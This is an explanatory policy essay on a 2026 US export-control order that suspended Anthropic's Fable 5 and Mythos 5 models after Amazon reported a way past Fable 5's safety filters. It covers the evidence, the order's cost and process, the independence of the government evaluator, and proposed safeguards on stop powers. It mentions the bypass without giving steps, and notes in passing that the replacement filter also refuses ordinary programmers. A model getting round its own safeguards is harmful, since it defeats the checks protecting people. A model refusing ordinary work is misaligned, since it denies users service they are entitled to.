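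The evidence looks thin. Anthropic later tried the examples from Amazon's report on other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all the models it tested could write the same demonstration code. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report after Anthropic shared it, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. The government's better argument is that a bypass shown on an easy task might also work on a hard one, where Fable 5 could do things other models couldn't. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities. It also says that researchers at CAISSI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own specialists thought well of safeguards it had treated as inadequate. CAISSI's own report would be better evidence of this than Anthropic's summary.

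The order was also badly targeted. The alleged weakness was in Fable 5's filters, but the order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer filters by design and was available only to vetted organisations. The order restricted access by nationality, so if Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using the bypass, while the company would have had to lock out foreign engineers who might have been fixing it. A demand to block the technique, or to route hacking questions to an older model until a fix was ready, would have addressed the problem more directly. Sacks would reply that the government asked for a fix first.

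Speed is the strongest point in the order's favour. Officials went from a phone call to a worldwide shutdown in about a day. Correcting the order took much longer, though some of that time was spent building and testing the new filter.

Freifeld, who saw Lutnick's letter, reports that the reason it gave was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. The letter gave no supporting facts, and Anthropic says the government gave it evidence only verbally. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked which tests the department had relied on, whether other models had the same capability, when officials first told Anthropic of their concern, and what would get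 the restriction lifted. An order with proper written reasons would have answered most of these questions when it was issued.

Anthropic could have gone to court, but it was losing business daily and preparing to sell shares to the public, so negotiating made more sense. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Amodei took a hands-off role in the talks, which reduced friction. That may have been good tactics, but whether a safety order stays in force should not depend on who attends the meetings.

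The hardest question is whether the government treats AI companies equally. An official told Axios that other models had not reached Mythos's level and that any model that did would have to go through the government. Two weeks later, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, so Anthropic was not the only company affected. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order after a launch that officials had apparently not opposed.

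Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the dispute. Haste explains the order better than revenge does, since several companies had raised the alarm and the government lifted the controls within three weeks of a fix becoming likely. But outsiders could not tell from the letter whether the order was a safety decision or a punishment.

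### What the shutdown cost

The order recalled a model that, by Anthropic's count, was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Security teams lost a tool they were using to find flaws before attackers did. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the administration to reverse the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). In their letter, they said there was no "real risk to justify it".

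The suspension could have done far more damage. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and Anthropic's older models kept running, so few customers can have depended on it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* suggests that businesses whose software automatically adopts the newest model might have. The June case therefore shows little about what would happen if the government suddenly stopped a system that hospitals had used for two years.

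Foreign customers learned that the US government could cut them off. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. Nolan reports that European politicians renewed their calls for AI that no foreign government could switch off. If other countries respond by building their own frontier models, future American stop orders will reach fewer systems.

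### Success or warning?

Supporters of a power to stop AI systems can point to the Fable 5 suspension as a case in which it worked. A credible report arrived, Anthropic would not withdraw its product, and the government stopped it before anyone had shown serious harm. Loveless explains in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that when the danger may be grave, officials stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. Anthropic responded with a stronger filter, a team to watch for reports of new bypasses around the clock, and a promise of earlier access for government testers.

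Those promises are probably worth more than the filter. Blocking a technique 99% of the time is a modest gain if the technique only elicited things that weaker models do freely, and the filter also refuses requests from ordinary programmers.

Opponents say an agency shut down a commercial service "without warning, without evidence, and without process", as Legion's lawyer put it in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The first two complaints go too far, since officials had spent hours on the phone with Anthropic and had Amazon's report. The complaint about process is mostly right, and it bears on safety because a company that expects a rushed order may share less with the government. A legal expert asked Bloomberg Government why any developer would volunteer for official testing if it thought the results were wrong and the consequences this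 severe.

The case shows that a government can stop a hosted model quickly, but it is much weaker evidence that officials can tell which models need stopping.

### The independence of the government's evaluator

That judgement depends on technical advice, and in the United States the obvious source is CAISSI. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes this to The Information. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI.

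The Associated Press, citing two former government officials, reported on 8 November that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), describes a weak institution. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been filling in since. The centre has stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why.

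Critics told the AP that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. The June order suggests that officials might also want findings to support action against a company they dislike. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions, but said the president had set up his Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned a report on risks, and would keep the country in the lead.

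Evaluators can work closely with a president and still be honest, but the centre has no permanent director who could resist pressure. Without published reports, nobody outside would notice if a finding changed.

### The unpublished framework and the British review

The rules for testing new models are secret too. On 2 June, President Trump ordered officials to write a voluntary framework by 1 August. Under it, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The White House went through the framework with selected companies on 4 August and does not plan to publish it.

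*Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) describes the framework based partly on accounts from people briefed on it. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It leaves out open models, whose weights a stop order cannot recall. Officials from several agencies take part in each review. Fortune (2026) reports that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers.

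A small developer can't find out whether the framework covers it. Evaluators have good reason to keep their test questions secret, but that doesn't explain why the framework's coverage is secret too. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a post by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. More than two dozen groups from the left and right asked for the text in September, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026), but it was still secret on 6 October. On the day of the briefing, the White House declined to tell Semafor whether it would release the framework, though an official said it had been finished on time.

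Foreign evaluators could provide a second opinion, but only if companies give them access. AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. But Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, presumably AISI. People in Britain feared that the US government would become the only one to review frontier models. Semafor gives no reason for the decision and no response from the institute. On the same day, Anthropic offered wide access to METR, which had investigated the OpenAI attack.

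METR may well be better at investigating a company's conduct, but it can't replace a second government's laboratory. If only American officials have tested a model and they don't share the results, British regulators will have to trust the American decision on whether to stop it.

### Designs that limit abuse

The June order had no fixed end date, and that may be its easiest fault to repair. Suppose keeping a model offline costs its users and developer $20 million a day, and officials see a 1% chance that a newly reported bypass will lead to $20 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million, so a three-day stop costing $60 million is worthwhile if it gives experts time to test the report. If they then find no unusual danger, another 16 days offline would cost $320 million for almost no benefit. Evidence that justifies a short stop may not justify a long one, so an order should lapse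 unless officials present stronger evidence. A 14-day order would have expired on 26 June, and Lutnick would have had to make a fresh case for keeping Fable 5 off the market.

A deadline can also be too short. If a real fix takes a month and the court is too busy to act before the order expires, a dangerous model could come back into use. The law could let a judge extend the order while the company finishes the work.

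Requiring a warrant would mean a judge reviewed the order before it was issued. Officials had most of a day between Amazon's call and Lutnick's letter, enough time for an urgent application. A judge could have asked what the bypass let people do with Fable 5 that they couldn't already do with other models. But judges know little about hacking, may hear only the government's side in an emergency, and tend to defer to the government on national security. A warrant is therefore better protection against an order with no basis than against an honest mistake. The AI Kill Switch Act instead provides for court review after the order is issued and sets no deadline for a ruling.

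Giving written reasons would take even less time. Officials could name the type of danger in the order, explain why a milder step would not work and list what the company must change. They could put the technique itself in a classified annex. Sacks and Anthropic were arguing about the case in public within a day, so secrecy can't have required officials to leave the facts out of the letter.

An independent regulator whose leaders the president could not dismiss at will would make favouritism harder, but it might grow too close to the companies it deals with every week. Legal independence would not be enough without money and staff. The AP calls CAISSI an independent division of the Commerce Department, yet it still has no permanent director.

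Separating the evaluator from the enforcer would have changed the June case the most. Administration officials received Amazon's warning, judged it, issued the order and decided when Anthropic had done enough. Under a divided system, the warning would go first to technical staff, who would test it on several companies' models and send their finding to both the enforcer and the company. An official who overruled the finding would have to explain why. That would make it harder to stop a harmless model or ignore a dangerous one, provided the evaluators did not report to the official making the decision.

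Even if Congress passed a stop power that required warrants, reasons and expiry dates, a commerce secretary could still avoid these safeguards by sending an "is informed" letter instead. To prevent abuse, the law would have to say that officials may restrict access to AI models only through the new procedure, at least inside the United States.

### What further cases would show

One order is not enough to show a pattern in how a government uses its power to stop AI systems. An order against a company on good terms with the administration would add evidence, as would a court ruling on a disputed order. Decisions not to act matter just as much, because a government that never stops a harmless model may be one that never stops any model.

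To study both kinds of error, an outside body could keep a register of every serious warning that officials receive about a model, including those that lead to no order. Suppose that after three years it held 30 warnings, and 10 had led to restrictions. A laboratory would retest all 30 models without knowing which ones officials had restricted. If it found an unusual danger in 9 of the 10 restricted models and 2 of the other 20, officials would be choosing well. If it found such a danger in 3 of the 10 and 6 of the 20, the rate would be 30% in both groups, and officials would be doing no better than choosing at random.

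Favouritism is easier to test, and testing it doesn't require waiting for another emergency. Two groups of officials could read the same 40 invented warnings, with the companies' names swapped between the groups. If officials restricted a model more often when the warning named a company in a dispute with the government, Congress would have a good reason to keep company names out of the first technical review.
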